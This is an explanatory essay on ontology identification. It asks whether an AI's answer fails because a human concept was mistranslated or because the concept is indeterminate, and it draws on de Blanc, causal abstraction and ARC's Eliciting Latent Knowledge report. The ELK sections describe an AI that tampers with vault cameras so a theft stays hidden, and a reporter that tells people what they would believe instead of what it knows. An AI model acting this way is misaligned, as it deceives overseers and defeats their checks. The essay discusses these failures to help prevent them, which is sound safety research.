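# When a human concept gives no trustworthy answer: failed translation or an indeterminate concept

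## Two reasons a human concept may give no trustworthy answer

People sort the world with concepts such as person, diamond, alive and healthy. An AI system may represent the same world with different variables, many of which have no everyday name, so its answers to human questions depend on translating its terms into human ones. It may fail to give a trustworthy answer for two reasons. The translation may be faulty, in which case the question has a right answer but the system doesn't give it. Or the concept may be indeterminate for the case in question, so that even someone who knew every fact and understood the language perfectly would have no single right answer to give. These failures can look alike from the outside, but engineers can fix only the first, because in the second there is no right answer to recover.

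Suppose a machine scans Ana in Paris and builds an exact copy of her body and brain in a room in another city. The original stays in Paris, unharmed, and the copy wakes with all of Ana's memories up to the scan. Someone asks an AI that monitors both places whether Ana is in the room. Even if the AI's description of the situation is correct down to the last atom, people who accept that description will still disagree about the answer.

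In a different case, nobody has copied Ana. She is at home in Paris, and the room contains a wax figure of her. The AI answers that Ana is in the room. That is wrong, and anyone who knew the facts would say so without hesitation.

### World models and de Blanc's problem

A world model, or ontology, is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) offers a working test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), which counts a record as part of the world model if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. According to the paper, factual knowledge in current agents built on language models is implicit in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and partly unreliable. So an engineer usually has no labelled entry for "Ana" to look up.

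A human concept may have no matching machine concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human and machine concepts as two sets that overlap only in part, with some concepts in each set missing from the other. Using the same word for a human concept and a machine concept doesn't guarantee that they match. In the paper's example, the machine's concept of sentiment differs from the human one.

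Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits the first definition of the resulting problem to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc considers an agent whose programmers wrote its goal in terms of one world model, and which later adopts a better one. In one of his examples, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then moves to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so it is unclear what the agent should now aim for.

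Designers can avoid the question by writing the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for it. For example, the wax figure would satisfy a goal about camera images of Ana.

De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns each state of O₀ a number for how desirable it is. U cannot take a state of O₁ as input, so de Blanc looks for a map φ from O₁ back to O₀. To score a new state, the agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state, then applies U. The combined function, U∘φ, is a goal defined on the new model.

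De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so a new state may correspond to a probability distribution over old states. If O₀ has n₀ states and O₁ has n₁, then φ is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns, and each column lists the probabilities for one new state. The utility of a new state x is the average of the old states' utilities weighted by these probabilities, Σₛ φ(s|x)·U(s). Colthurst (2013) objected that U(φ(x)) would climb in sudden steps, but a reply to that post pointed out that a stochastic φ can shift its probabilities gradually, so the average changes gradually too.

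De Blanc chooses φ using only the structure of the models, ignoring any labels people have given the states. He adds a second map back from O₀ to O₁ and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, working out the result of an action there, and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give similar predictions of the agent's sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches using Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another) and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

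He tried this on an agent whose old model is a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best φ from ten runs of the search maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle cell has no obvious counterpart, and φ maps it to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. U∘φ is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

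It is a very small success, as de Blanc acknowledges. He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it requires too much computation for large ones. He left the general problem open. Later work on the problem is often called ontology identification, which the tutorial *Ontology identification* describes as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in unforeseen ways. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has posed a closely related problem, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people need to know whether the diamond is still there.

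### Concept maps and their regions of validity

De Blanc's φ connects two models that belong to the same agent. For the questions about Ana, we need a slightly different object, a concept map, which takes states of the AI's world model to answers in human concepts. Like φ, it goes from the unfamiliar model back to the familiar terms. The map for "Ana is in the room" takes whatever the AI represents about the room and returns yes, no or nothing.

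No concept map is trustworthy in every state. Its region of validity is the set of states in which people can rely on its answers. A map that recognises Ana by the shape of her face might be right for years, because ordinarily nothing else in the building has her face. A situation with the wax figure in it is outside that region, because the map still relies on face shape, which no longer distinguishes Ana from everything else in the building.

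The size or simplicity of a change may not determine whether a concept stays inside its region. In an example from the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, left for right. Every organ looks normal, but the dog's molecules are mirrored too, so it cannot digest any food on Earth and will starve. A map for "the dog is healthy" that had learned from ordinary dogs might well return yes. Mirroring a diamond doesn't change the answer to "is the diamond still in the vault?", since nobody cares which way round a diamond is. The geometric change is the same in both cases, but the features that matter to people are different, and a system can't work out which features matter from the geometry.

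Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one, makes the requirements for a good map more exact. The map has to respect interventions, which are deliberate changes to a variable. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) compare two procedures. The first is to intervene in the detailed model, work out the consequences and translate the result into the simple model. The second is to translate the intervention itself and work out its consequences in the simple model. Both must give the same result. In symbols, τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I)), where τ translates states, ω translates interventions, I is an intervention on the detailed model M, M* is the simple model and "Solve" gives the states that satisfy a model's equations. A face-shape map fails this test because moving Ana from Paris to Rome, or back into the room, doesn't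 change its answer as long as the wax figure stays where it is. The theory also allows some interventions to have no translation. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where the simple model tracks only each group's total vote. Running an advertisement has a clear counterpart in the simple model, but forcing the vote of voter number 3 does not, because that alone doesn't fix any group's total. Under their later definition, such an intervention has no translation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) likewise permits maps that cover only some states, and in *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make both τ and ω partial functions, which can optionally send uncovered states to a special "undefined" value. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) instead treats an intervention in the simple model as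 a probability distribution over all the detailed interventions that could correspond to it.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI models, already use explanations that apply only to limited regions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines a GPT language model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Its method assigns different groups of inputs to different simple causal models, rather than seeking one that covers everything the network does. Inputs that fit none of them go to a "trivial" model, which is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. Assigning more inputs to the explanatory models strengthens the overall hypothesis but may make it less accurate. The designers of any concept map face the same tradeoff when they decide how far to extend its region.

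A blank in a map, or a warning that a state lies outside the map's region, doesn't show why there is no trustworthy answer. The human question may have an answer that this map can't provide, or it may have no answer.

### Four combinations of map and concept

Translation fails when the human concept has a right answer but the concept map does not return it. A concept is indeterminate when all the facts and its full meaning together leave no single right answer. Here, a map is sound in a given state if it returns the right answer when there is one and declines to choose when there is none. Otherwise it is broken in that state. Indeterminacy is a feature of the concept rather than the map, so a map can be sound or broken whether or not the concept is indeterminate.

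| | The concept settles the case | The concept leaves the case unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound map** | The room is empty and Ana is in Paris. The map returns "no", correctly. | The copy is in the room. The map returns neither "yes" nor "no" and marks the question as unsettled. |
| **Broken map** | A wax figure is in the room. The map returns "yes". This is a failed translation. | The copy is in the room. The map returns a confident "yes", although the concept supports no single answer. |

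The table's right-hand column assumes that copying leaves the question about Ana open. Many philosophers would deny that, and the lack of agreement doesn't prove them wrong, because people can disagree about a question that has a definite answer.

Language models in everyday use often produce failed translations. *Alignment Games* (2026) cites a widely shared AI answer to a question about the difference between a sauce and a dressing, which said that sauces add flavour to food while dressings protect wounds. "Dressing" has both a culinary and a medical meaning, but only the culinary one fit the question.

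A faulty translation can also err toward caution. For example, it might classify the wax figure as a philosophically difficult case when the answer is plainly "no". So when an AI reports that a concept is indeterminate, the cause may still be a failed translation.

People tend to overlook the combination in the bottom right cell, because a system's clear, confident answer gives them little reason to ask whether the concept had an answer at all. The usual checks don't help much. Suppose engineers test the face-shape map on thousands of situations with known answers. The test can expose the mistake about the wax figure, but it can't check the "yes" about the copy, because there is no correct label to compare it with. Later events won't refute that "yes" either.

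*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a real pattern of this kind. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces just one. In 2023, for example, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue. The paper sets aside cases where one sense of a word is clearly correct, which excludes the salad dressing example and leaves roughly the right-hand column of the table.

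Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time. They think models differ because users ask the same few systems a vast range of questions, tend to treat the output as the final answer, and have no procedure for appealing it as they would a court's ruling. They also accept that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful. Their evidence is a set of illustrative cases, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The cases also involve contested social terms, and the pattern may not hold for questions about copied people or mirror-imaged dogs.

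### Ignorance of the facts

Both failures differ from not knowing what happened. Suppose the cameras in the room are off and the AI gives a 50% probability that Ana, the original and only Ana, has walked in. The concept is clear and the map may be working perfectly, but the AI lacks evidence that someone could get by opening the door.

The same probability can result from a missing fact or from a concept that gives no answer, and the number alone doesn't show which. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent may know for certain that it's standing in the middle of five cells, and φ will still divide that cell almost evenly between two old ones. If its goal had been to stand in the old second cell, U∘φ would give the new middle cell a value of about 0.5, the same value as a coin-flip chance of standing in the right place, even though the agent has nothing left to find out about where it is. Similarly,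 an AI could assign 50% to the statement that Ana is in the room because it can't see inside, or because it sees everything and has split the copy evenly between yes and no.

More observation resolves ignorance. If the translation failed, people need a better map, and the AI's world model may already contain the facts needed to build it. If the concept is unsettled, people can stipulate a more precise meaning, or they can drop the question and ask others that do have answers. For example, they can ask whether there is a living woman in the room who remembers Ana's childhood (there is), and whether hers is the body that Ana's neighbours saw in Paris this morning (it isn't).

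### Three forms of indeterminacy

Some concepts give no definite answer in borderline cases. "Tall" picks out a single property, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues put it, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Similarly, Ana might have one foot over the threshold when someone asks the question, or the machine might have assembled two thirds of the copy. People would hesitate to answer, and more measurement wouldn't help them.

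The finished copy raises a different difficulty. She is a complete, conscious woman sitting in the room, so nothing about the case is marginal, but people could apply the concept of being Ana to her in at least two ways. One rule is that Ana is whoever has Ana's body, which makes only the woman in Paris Ana. Another is that anyone with Ana's memories and character is Ana, which makes the woman in the room Ana as well. Until now these rules have hardly ever given different answers, because people's memories travel with their bodies, so past usage can't show which rule speakers meant. Such rules are competing extensions, which are two or more ways of carrying a concept into new cases that agree on all familiar cases and differ on new ones.

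De Blanc's corridor is a small example of this. He remarks that, stretching plausibility a bit, the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor turned out longer than expected. "The right end" and "the fourth cell" are different places in a five-cell corridor, but they were the same place in the four-cell model, so the original goal could be defined without distinguishing them.

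The term "artificial general intelligence" has arguably reached a similar point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the same system can count as AGI under one working definition and not under another. Some surveys of experts use the standard of unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The choice of standard hardly mattered for a program that could only play chess, but it matters once a system does well on one and poorly on the other.

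An empty concept is one meant to pick out something that does not exist as described. Miasma, the bad air that physicians once blamed for epidemics, is a typical example. Pärnpuu discusses the related problem of "warrantless goals", such as an instruction to find the speaker's sister when the speaker has no sister. In Ana's case, someone might assume that each person has one indivisible soul and ask whether hers went to the room or stayed in Paris. If there are no such souls, both answers rest on a false assumption.

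Empty concepts fit the definition of indeterminacy less neatly than the others. If asked whether there is miasma in the room, one could simply say no, because miasma doesn't exist. The answer becomes unsettled when someone asks whether the word should now stand for foul air, the germs that actually spread disease, or nothing at all.

These forms can combine. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, "harmful" might mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if everyone agrees that it means emotional harm, some cases will remain borderline. Similarly, if everyone agreed to identify Ana by her memories, a copy with half of them would still be a borderline case.

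*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) draws different distinctions. It identifies three things the term "AI" might lack: a single class of things it refers to, accepted conditions for applying it, and a unified kind of thing behind it. The paper argues that lacking one of these doesn't logically entail lacking another. This caution is useful because a concept can lack a common essence and still have plenty of clear cases. A spam filter and a chess engine may share little underneath, but it doesn't follow that every question about them is unsettled.

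*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that high-level concepts have repeatedly changed their boundaries, split and merged over the history of inquiry. If copying people became routine, courts and families might settle on one way of speaking about it within a generation. A concept map that had correctly left the question open would then be out of date, even though nothing inside the AI had changed.

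### What is in dispute

Much of the disagreement about these failures is over whether concepts such as personal identity really are unsettled. Someone who believes that there is always a further fact about where Ana is will move the copying case into the left-hand column of the table, because on that view a map that gives no answer is broken. A similar disagreement came up in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*. One participant argued that if a concept has no true boundary, there is no fact of the matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee safe answers. Another replied that the true rule for a concept need not cover every case, and that the AI could answer "ambiguous" when someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it. An AI that looks only for plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe could then leave such cases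 open.

Another open dispute is whether anything in an AI's outputs or internal workings reliably distinguishes a failed translation from an indeterminate concept. Either can produce a blank, a wavering answer, a probability near one half or a confident "yes". A detector might need to know so much about what people mean that it would already have solved the translation problem.

People also disagree about whether a detector should distinguish the two reasons. An operator who refuses to act on any untrustworthy answer will do nothing about either the wax figure or the copy, and may see little value in a finer diagnosis. Others want engineers to repair the map when translation fails and people to deliberate about the concept when it is indeterminate. For them, a detector that confuses the two will send the problem to the wrong group.

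## The view that only clear cases need an answer

An AI that can't say whether the copy in the room is Ana might still be safe to use if the questions people's safety depends on have clear answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the fullest argument for this view in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's report on the diamond in the vault. They want an AI to answer correctly whenever the answer would be obvious to someone who knew what was going on, and they think there is a good chance that this would be enough.

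### The vault and the reporter

The vault is a building full of sensors and of actuators such as locks and motors. An AI operates them to protect a diamond from thieves, often in combinations too complicated for the owners to follow. The AI's main part is a predictor, a model trained to predict from camera footage what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video this model scores highly.

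This search might find actions that stop a thief, but it might also find actions that let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it, because the video would look the same either way. Extra cameras make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them because a capable enough system might fool every camera. They also think it would be dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

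The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. Engineers could therefore add a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", from the predictor's internal state. People would often mislabel the cases that worry the engineers most, so the engineers could train the reporter on easier cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people understand everything that happens. They would hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

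To explain how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

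A direct translator is a reporter that computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It finds the diamond among the points in space and checks which of the human options that location falls under. A human simulator ignores what the predictor has computed about those points and uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the corresponding footage and actions, c the correct map from the predictor's variables to the human ones, and h the inference people make from what they see. The direct translator computes its answer from c(z), and the human simulator computes its answer from h(v(z)). Whenever people can tell what happened, c(z) and h(v(z)) agree, so both reporters get the same score in training. If people mislabel an example, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their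 mistake. If a thief leaves a fake good enough to deceive a viewer, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes", just as a visitor who glanced at the wax figure would report that Ana was in the room.

Most of the report is a search for a reliable way to train the direct translator. The researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, not likely. The breaker finds one for every method in the report.

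### The questions the report sets aside

ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This description assumes that a correct map exists for the questions ARC cares about. In reply to a reader, one of the report's writers gave the example of an AI that has discovered new physics and thinks in terms of strings in a four-dimensional space. The strings still make up tables and chairs, and an AI clever enough to discover them could easily work out which strings are the chairs. The worry is that training may give the AI no reason to use that translation when it answers questions.

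The questions that Christiano and colleagues chose make the assumption plausible. They call their aim "narrow" elicitation. They want answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They exclude "definitional ambiguity", and they don't require the AI to explain concepts that people lack. So their aim covers the question about the wax figure but not the one about Ana's copy.

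Their test for whether a proposed method has failed has the same restriction. A method fails only if the AI gives an answer A when it knew that another answer, A′, was better. The question must also be unambiguously about something in the real world. If it asks for a quantity, the difference between A and A′ must be large compared with any vagueness in how people define that quantity.

They also suggest a forgiving rule for scoring answers in training. The reporter gets a penalty of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and 0 otherwise. This protects an honest reporter from arbitrary differences in how people label things. But the reporter also gets the same score whether it answers "yes", "no" or "unsettled" about Ana's copy. Training with this rule doesn't directly favor any of these answers, so the reporter could easily learn to say "yes" with complete confidence.

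Restricting attention to clear cases is a sensible way to organise research. Every method in the report fails on some question with a clear answer, so there is little point in arguing about what a reporter should say when a question has no clear answer. Christiano and colleagues advise most readers to focus on this reason for the restriction. They also make the much bolder claim that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, which depends on how they handle borderline cases.

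### Asking why things look as they do

In one borderline case, an AI describes the world as fundamental fields that change constantly, so its model contains no object that lasts from one minute to the next. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Christiano and colleagues think it should still say yes. In the person's model, the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

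Now suppose that at 7:05 someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical-looking one. The AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, since the real reason is that someone chose a replacement to match.

Finally, suppose that someone replaced the whole chair between 7:05 and 7:06, one tiny piece at a time. It's less clear whether to call it the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is still the wrong explanation for why it looks the same. The same is true of the ship of Theseus, whose planks people replace one by one over many years. There may be no answer to whether it is still the same ship, but it looks the same because people tend to choose new parts that resemble the old ones.

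The method matters more when the camera shows people. Footage of a contented person at home could be genuine, or it could come from a moving picture held in front of the lens, an automaton, an actor, or a person whose neurons tiny computers now control. In each abnormal case, someone had to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture, for example, could have shown almost anything. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary history from the others, but it doesn't have to describe the others in any detail. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an account of a kidnapping and a replacement, because the listener would at least learn that the ordinary explanation is wrong.

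They accept that some interference will escape this test. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain disturbed a neuron. The reporter may attribute his answer to randomness. Alice never had a more specific explanation, so the machines haven't made any of her beliefs false. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of Bob's brain produces "Paris", it would be wrong to say that Bob answered because he learned it in school. So narrow elicitation can detect interference that replaces a cause people believed in, but not interference with events they already considered random.

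In the harder case of miasma, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people asking it questions believe that bad air does. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to teach them about germs. Christiano and colleagues say they would never count a mistake about miasma against a training method, because the human concept isn't rich enough to support unambiguous claims. Deciding what the AI should say would be a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

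Their intuition, though, is that if ten people fall ill after a party, and the AI's overseers can explain such clusters of illness only by miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present. Something real produced the pattern, and "miasma" can stand for that. They would also say that the AI should not blame miasma if a bioterrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, because the poisoner only happened to produce the same pattern.

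This intuition amounts to a choice about how to extend an empty concept. It makes "miasma" refer to whatever usually causes the clusters of illness, which turns out to be germs, so a foul but germ-free cellar would contain no miasma. A physician of the time might have cared just as much about the smell and said the cellar was full of it. Asking about causes doesn't settle which answer is right, because people built their beliefs about the cause into the word.

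In the last example, an AI creates a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't think the AI needs to answer "is that really a strawberry?", because it's unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. They recommend asking where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, but the best explanation of this one in human terms may be that its atoms came together by chance, or that something happened which people can't understand.

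If someone wants a strawberry that grew on a plant, the AI might make the plant from scratch too. Then it is unclear what counts as a strawberry plant, so the person asks where the plant came from. An ordinary plant grew from a seed of an earlier plant. If the plant is ordinary, tracing its ancestors back eventually leads to one that existed before the AI did anything strange, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. The aim is to find a clear case in the past and trace an ordinary path from it to the present.

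The method works well for Ana's copy. If someone asks why the woman in the room remembers Ana's childhood, the reporter can answer that a machine scanned Ana in Paris and built a second body with the same memories. People who identify Ana by her body and people who identify her by her memories can both accept this answer, and it tells them much of what they need to know.

It is less clear what counts as an ordinary history. A carpenter who mends a chair leg also matches the wood so that the chair looks the same, and few owners would say that someone had swapped their chair. Replacing every piece in a minute is plainly different, but there are many cases in between, and the causal question doesn't determine where ordinary repair stops. This problem may be easier to accept than the original one, because the reporter can say how much someone replaced, when and why, and listeners can decide what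 counts as repair. But the reporter would then have to describe what happened, which is more than Christiano and colleagues ask of it.

### Ambiguity as an alarm

Christiano and colleagues argue that safe plans would largely avoid border cases, which would make those cases matter less. They compare a good future to protecting the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

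They sketch a procedure for this. The AI considers many possible futures, and a person uses the reporter to compare the people in them over the next 24 hours or so. Ana might see that she misses a meal in one future and eats in another, and prefer to let the Ana who ate decide what happens next. That Ana chooses who decides after her, and the chain continues for a long time. The AI predicts these choices and takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best. Each person judges only what happens nearby, so the early ones never have to evaluate a distant future full of unfamiliar things. By the time someone has to decide whether a strange form of life matters morally, they may have the concepts to do it.

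The first people in the chain only need to know that they will be safe. According to Christiano and colleagues, if the world is going in a good direction, people can judge this without deciding borderline cases. Once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. The AI doesn't need a correct answer for such a case, since people would want to reject any plan that leads to it.

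This is plausible for "alive" today. It is hard to think of anything Ana would welcome this week that would leave it unclear whether she was alive. "Healthy" and "happy" are different, because borderline cases are common in good lives. A woman with mild hay fever may be neither clearly healthy nor clearly unhealthy, though nothing has gone wrong. An alarm that responded to every such case would go off constantly. The argument works better if it applies only when a concept fails more seriously, as when two rules that used to give the same answers start to give different ones.

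That more serious kind can be harmless too. Suppose Ana wants a copy of herself to take a job abroad while she stays in Paris. She understands the procedure and agrees to it, and afterwards both women are well and glad it happened. The question of whether Ana is abroad may have no answer. But each woman is clearly alive and healthy, so the alarm as Christiano and colleagues state it would not go off. The alarm concerns people's condition, which is clear in most puzzles about who is who.

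The argument has more trouble if the machine takes Ana's body apart as it scans her. Ana has agreed to this as well, because she sees it as a way to travel. The woman who wakes at the other end is healthy. People who think Ana is her body will say the machine killed her, and people who think her memories are what count will say she arrived safely. Whether Ana is alive is now ambiguous, but whether anything has gone wrong depends on which group is right. An AI that took the ambiguity as proof of harm would stop Ana from travelling, as the first group would want, even though no one has shown that this group is right.

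Christiano and colleagues could reasonably answer that the AI would not dismantle Ana for now, and that wiser people could allow it later. They assume that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait, looking after the basics by present moral standards until people have worked out what they want. The alarm is then a cautious rule for a waiting period. It is much weaker as a general claim about ambiguity, and it would be of little use in a society that already travelled this way, because nearly everyone's survival would be open to the same question.

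Their procedure for passing on decisions handles copying better than the alarm does. If two women have an equal claim to be Ana tomorrow, Ana does not have to decide which of them is really her. She only has to say whom she would prefer to make the next choice, and she can compare the two women by what has happened to each of them. Christiano and colleagues also allow her to pick someone else entirely.

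Narrow elicitation can also miss a terrible outcome. In one example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends a lot of time making them. Narrow elicitation detects no problem because the viewer is clearly alive, healthy and happy throughout.

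For such cases, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the viewer with the many possible versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of them would think the paperclip outcome was bad, which suggests that something unusual happened to this viewer. They call this their current best guess but note a problem. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the comparison would make sanity look unusual. So they would also favour the conditions to which people are adapted.

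The argument has another gap. If the reporter need not be right in ambiguous cases, it may say "yes, Ana is alive" after the machine has taken her apart, and the operators get no warning. A system that searches for plans ending in a "yes" could even favour plans that lead to such cases. The best protection is to ask about causes, though the operators have to think of doing so. If they ask why the woman looks like Ana, an honest reporter has to mention that a machine built her, because that question has a clear answer and training can penalise a wrong one.

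### How far a reporter should extrapolate

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), written in response to ARC's request for feedback, challenges the idea that a reporter trained on clear cases could stay within them. The paper supposes that someone has found a general method for training reporters and tries to show that this would have consequences too strange to believe.

They consider a yes-or-no question, such as "is the diamond in the vault?", and a set C of cases in which it has an objective answer. Within C is an easy set E, which people can answer perfectly. In the vault, E might contain the plans that use only one actuator. Let T be the cases in C where the true answer is "yes", and B the cases where the reporter says "yes". They require two things of the method:

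- The reporter must be conservative, which means that it never says "yes" when the truth is "no" (B ⊆ T). It may wrongly say "no".
- The reporter must be helpful, which means that it says "yes" in at least one case outside E.

The method only has to work when the predictor has already done "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the predictor's internal values would give a conservative and helpful reporter.

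Suppose the method produces a reporter whose "yes" cases, B₁, are all correct and include at least one that people could not have labelled themselves. The engineers can add the new cases to the easy set, train a new predictor on different sensor data, and run the method again to get B₂. Since B₁ and B₂ both lie inside T, so does their union, and the combined reporter is still conservative. The engineers can repeat this for as long as they can find a predictor that does useful computation for the larger easy set. If they always can, E will grow until it includes all of C. A limited set of simple examples would then have produced correct answers to every case, however unfamiliar.

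The post shows that the process couldn't settle anywhere short of C, but it doesn't prove that the process would ever reach C. Its writers hoped for a proof that no such method can exist, and say they haven't found one.

They find the result suspicious because people often adjust a concept when they meet something unfamiliar, and there may be several sensible ways to do it. One of the writers describes a paragliding event that separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence, and the organisers chose a group for this person based on their goals. A reporter that handled such cases correctly would seem to need information about those goals, yet the engineers trained it only on factual questions.

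A designer might respond that the reporter should stop before it reaches unfamiliar cases. The post answers that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value. For example, a reporter will never see an object in every position during training, so it has to learn that moving or turning the object makes no difference. But it must not treat mirroring a dog the same way.

Narrow elicitation does better on this example than the post suggests. The dog's owner can ask whether the dog looks healthy simply because it is the same dog as yesterday and nothing has happened to it. The answer is no, since the surgeon has rearranged all its molecules, and a careful owner would then want to know more before going ahead. But the answer to the same question is also no for a mirrored diamond, even though the diamond is fine. Asking about causes lets people avoid the dangerous extrapolation, but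 it also stops some harmless ones.

Readers of the post found several weaknesses in the iteration. One reader pointed out that improvement can continue forever without getting far. For example, a program that decides whether an essay is about astrology might learn to ignore one blank space at the end of the text, then two, then three. Each step solves new cases, but the program only ever learns to ignore blank spaces. One of the post's writers agreed that the argument may need a stronger requirement, such as solving a certain percentage of the remaining cases each time.

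Others objected that no procedure can create information that was absent from the original examples. The reply was that the examples might contain more information than people realise, and the repeated steps might be a slow way of extracting it. This is possible in principle, but nobody in the discussion showed that it happens.

A more practical problem is that the argument works only if every "yes" is correct. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance of no mistakes after 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One of the writers suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and trusting them only when they agree. But a commenter constructed a family of reporters that all make the same mistake in the same 1% of cases, so checking for agreement would never remove those errors.

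The most damaging objection is that the post uses the set C inconsistently. It begins by leaving out cases in which the question has no objective answer, such as a diamond that someone has ground to dust. Later it argues that no reporter could plausibly answer everything in C, because some cases would require judgements about human goals. One commenter noted that the definition of C should have excluded those cases. A reporter that answers everything in C would be impressive but not absurd if C contains only clear cases, and there was never a good reason to expect suitable predictors for all of C if it also contains unclear ones. This supports ARC's restriction, and another commenter thought that the main danger lies in cases where it's perfectly clear what it means for the diamond to be there but people can't see whether it is.

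### A true answer that covers only some cases

One of the post's writers saw no way to guarantee a safe reporter without a true decision boundary, a correct division of all cases into "yes" and "no". A commenter replied that the true function can be partial, with no answer for some cases. The commenter wanted a reporter that recognises easy cases, solves some hard but unambiguous ones, and labels the rest "ambiguous".

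This answers the worry about the guarantee. Let U be the cases the concept leaves unsettled, which are neither true "yes" cases (those in T) nor true "no" cases. A conservative reporter outputs "yes" only for cases in T. Combining two such reporters gives a third with the same property, so even endless repetition would never produce a "yes" in U. People can have a guarantee about the diamond without deciding what to say about a diamond taken apart and rebuilt molecule by molecule.

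But the reporter still has to find the boundary between T and U. To be useful, it must answer "yes" in some unfamiliar cases, but it is safe only if none of those cases belongs to U. The easy examples don't show where the boundary is, because people chose them for being easy. The commenter admitted that there might be no way to test whether a case is ambiguous. Engineers could add known puzzles, such as the diamond dust, with the label "ambiguous", but the reporter would still have to generalise to puzzles that nobody has imagined.

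The predictor might supply part of the missing information. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that already understands everything relevant about how people use language, including how they discuss hypothetical cases. Before anyone trains a reporter, such an AI may have learned a great deal about how far people will stretch the word "diamond". This makes it less mysterious how purely factual answers could yield knowledge of human goals, the puzzle raised in the post, because the answers only have to show the reporter which of the predictor's existing concepts to use. It is still a large assumption that the predictor already has this understanding. Another commenter thought the post's surprising result came mainly from a similar assumption, that engineers can always find a predictor whose computations are close to what they need.

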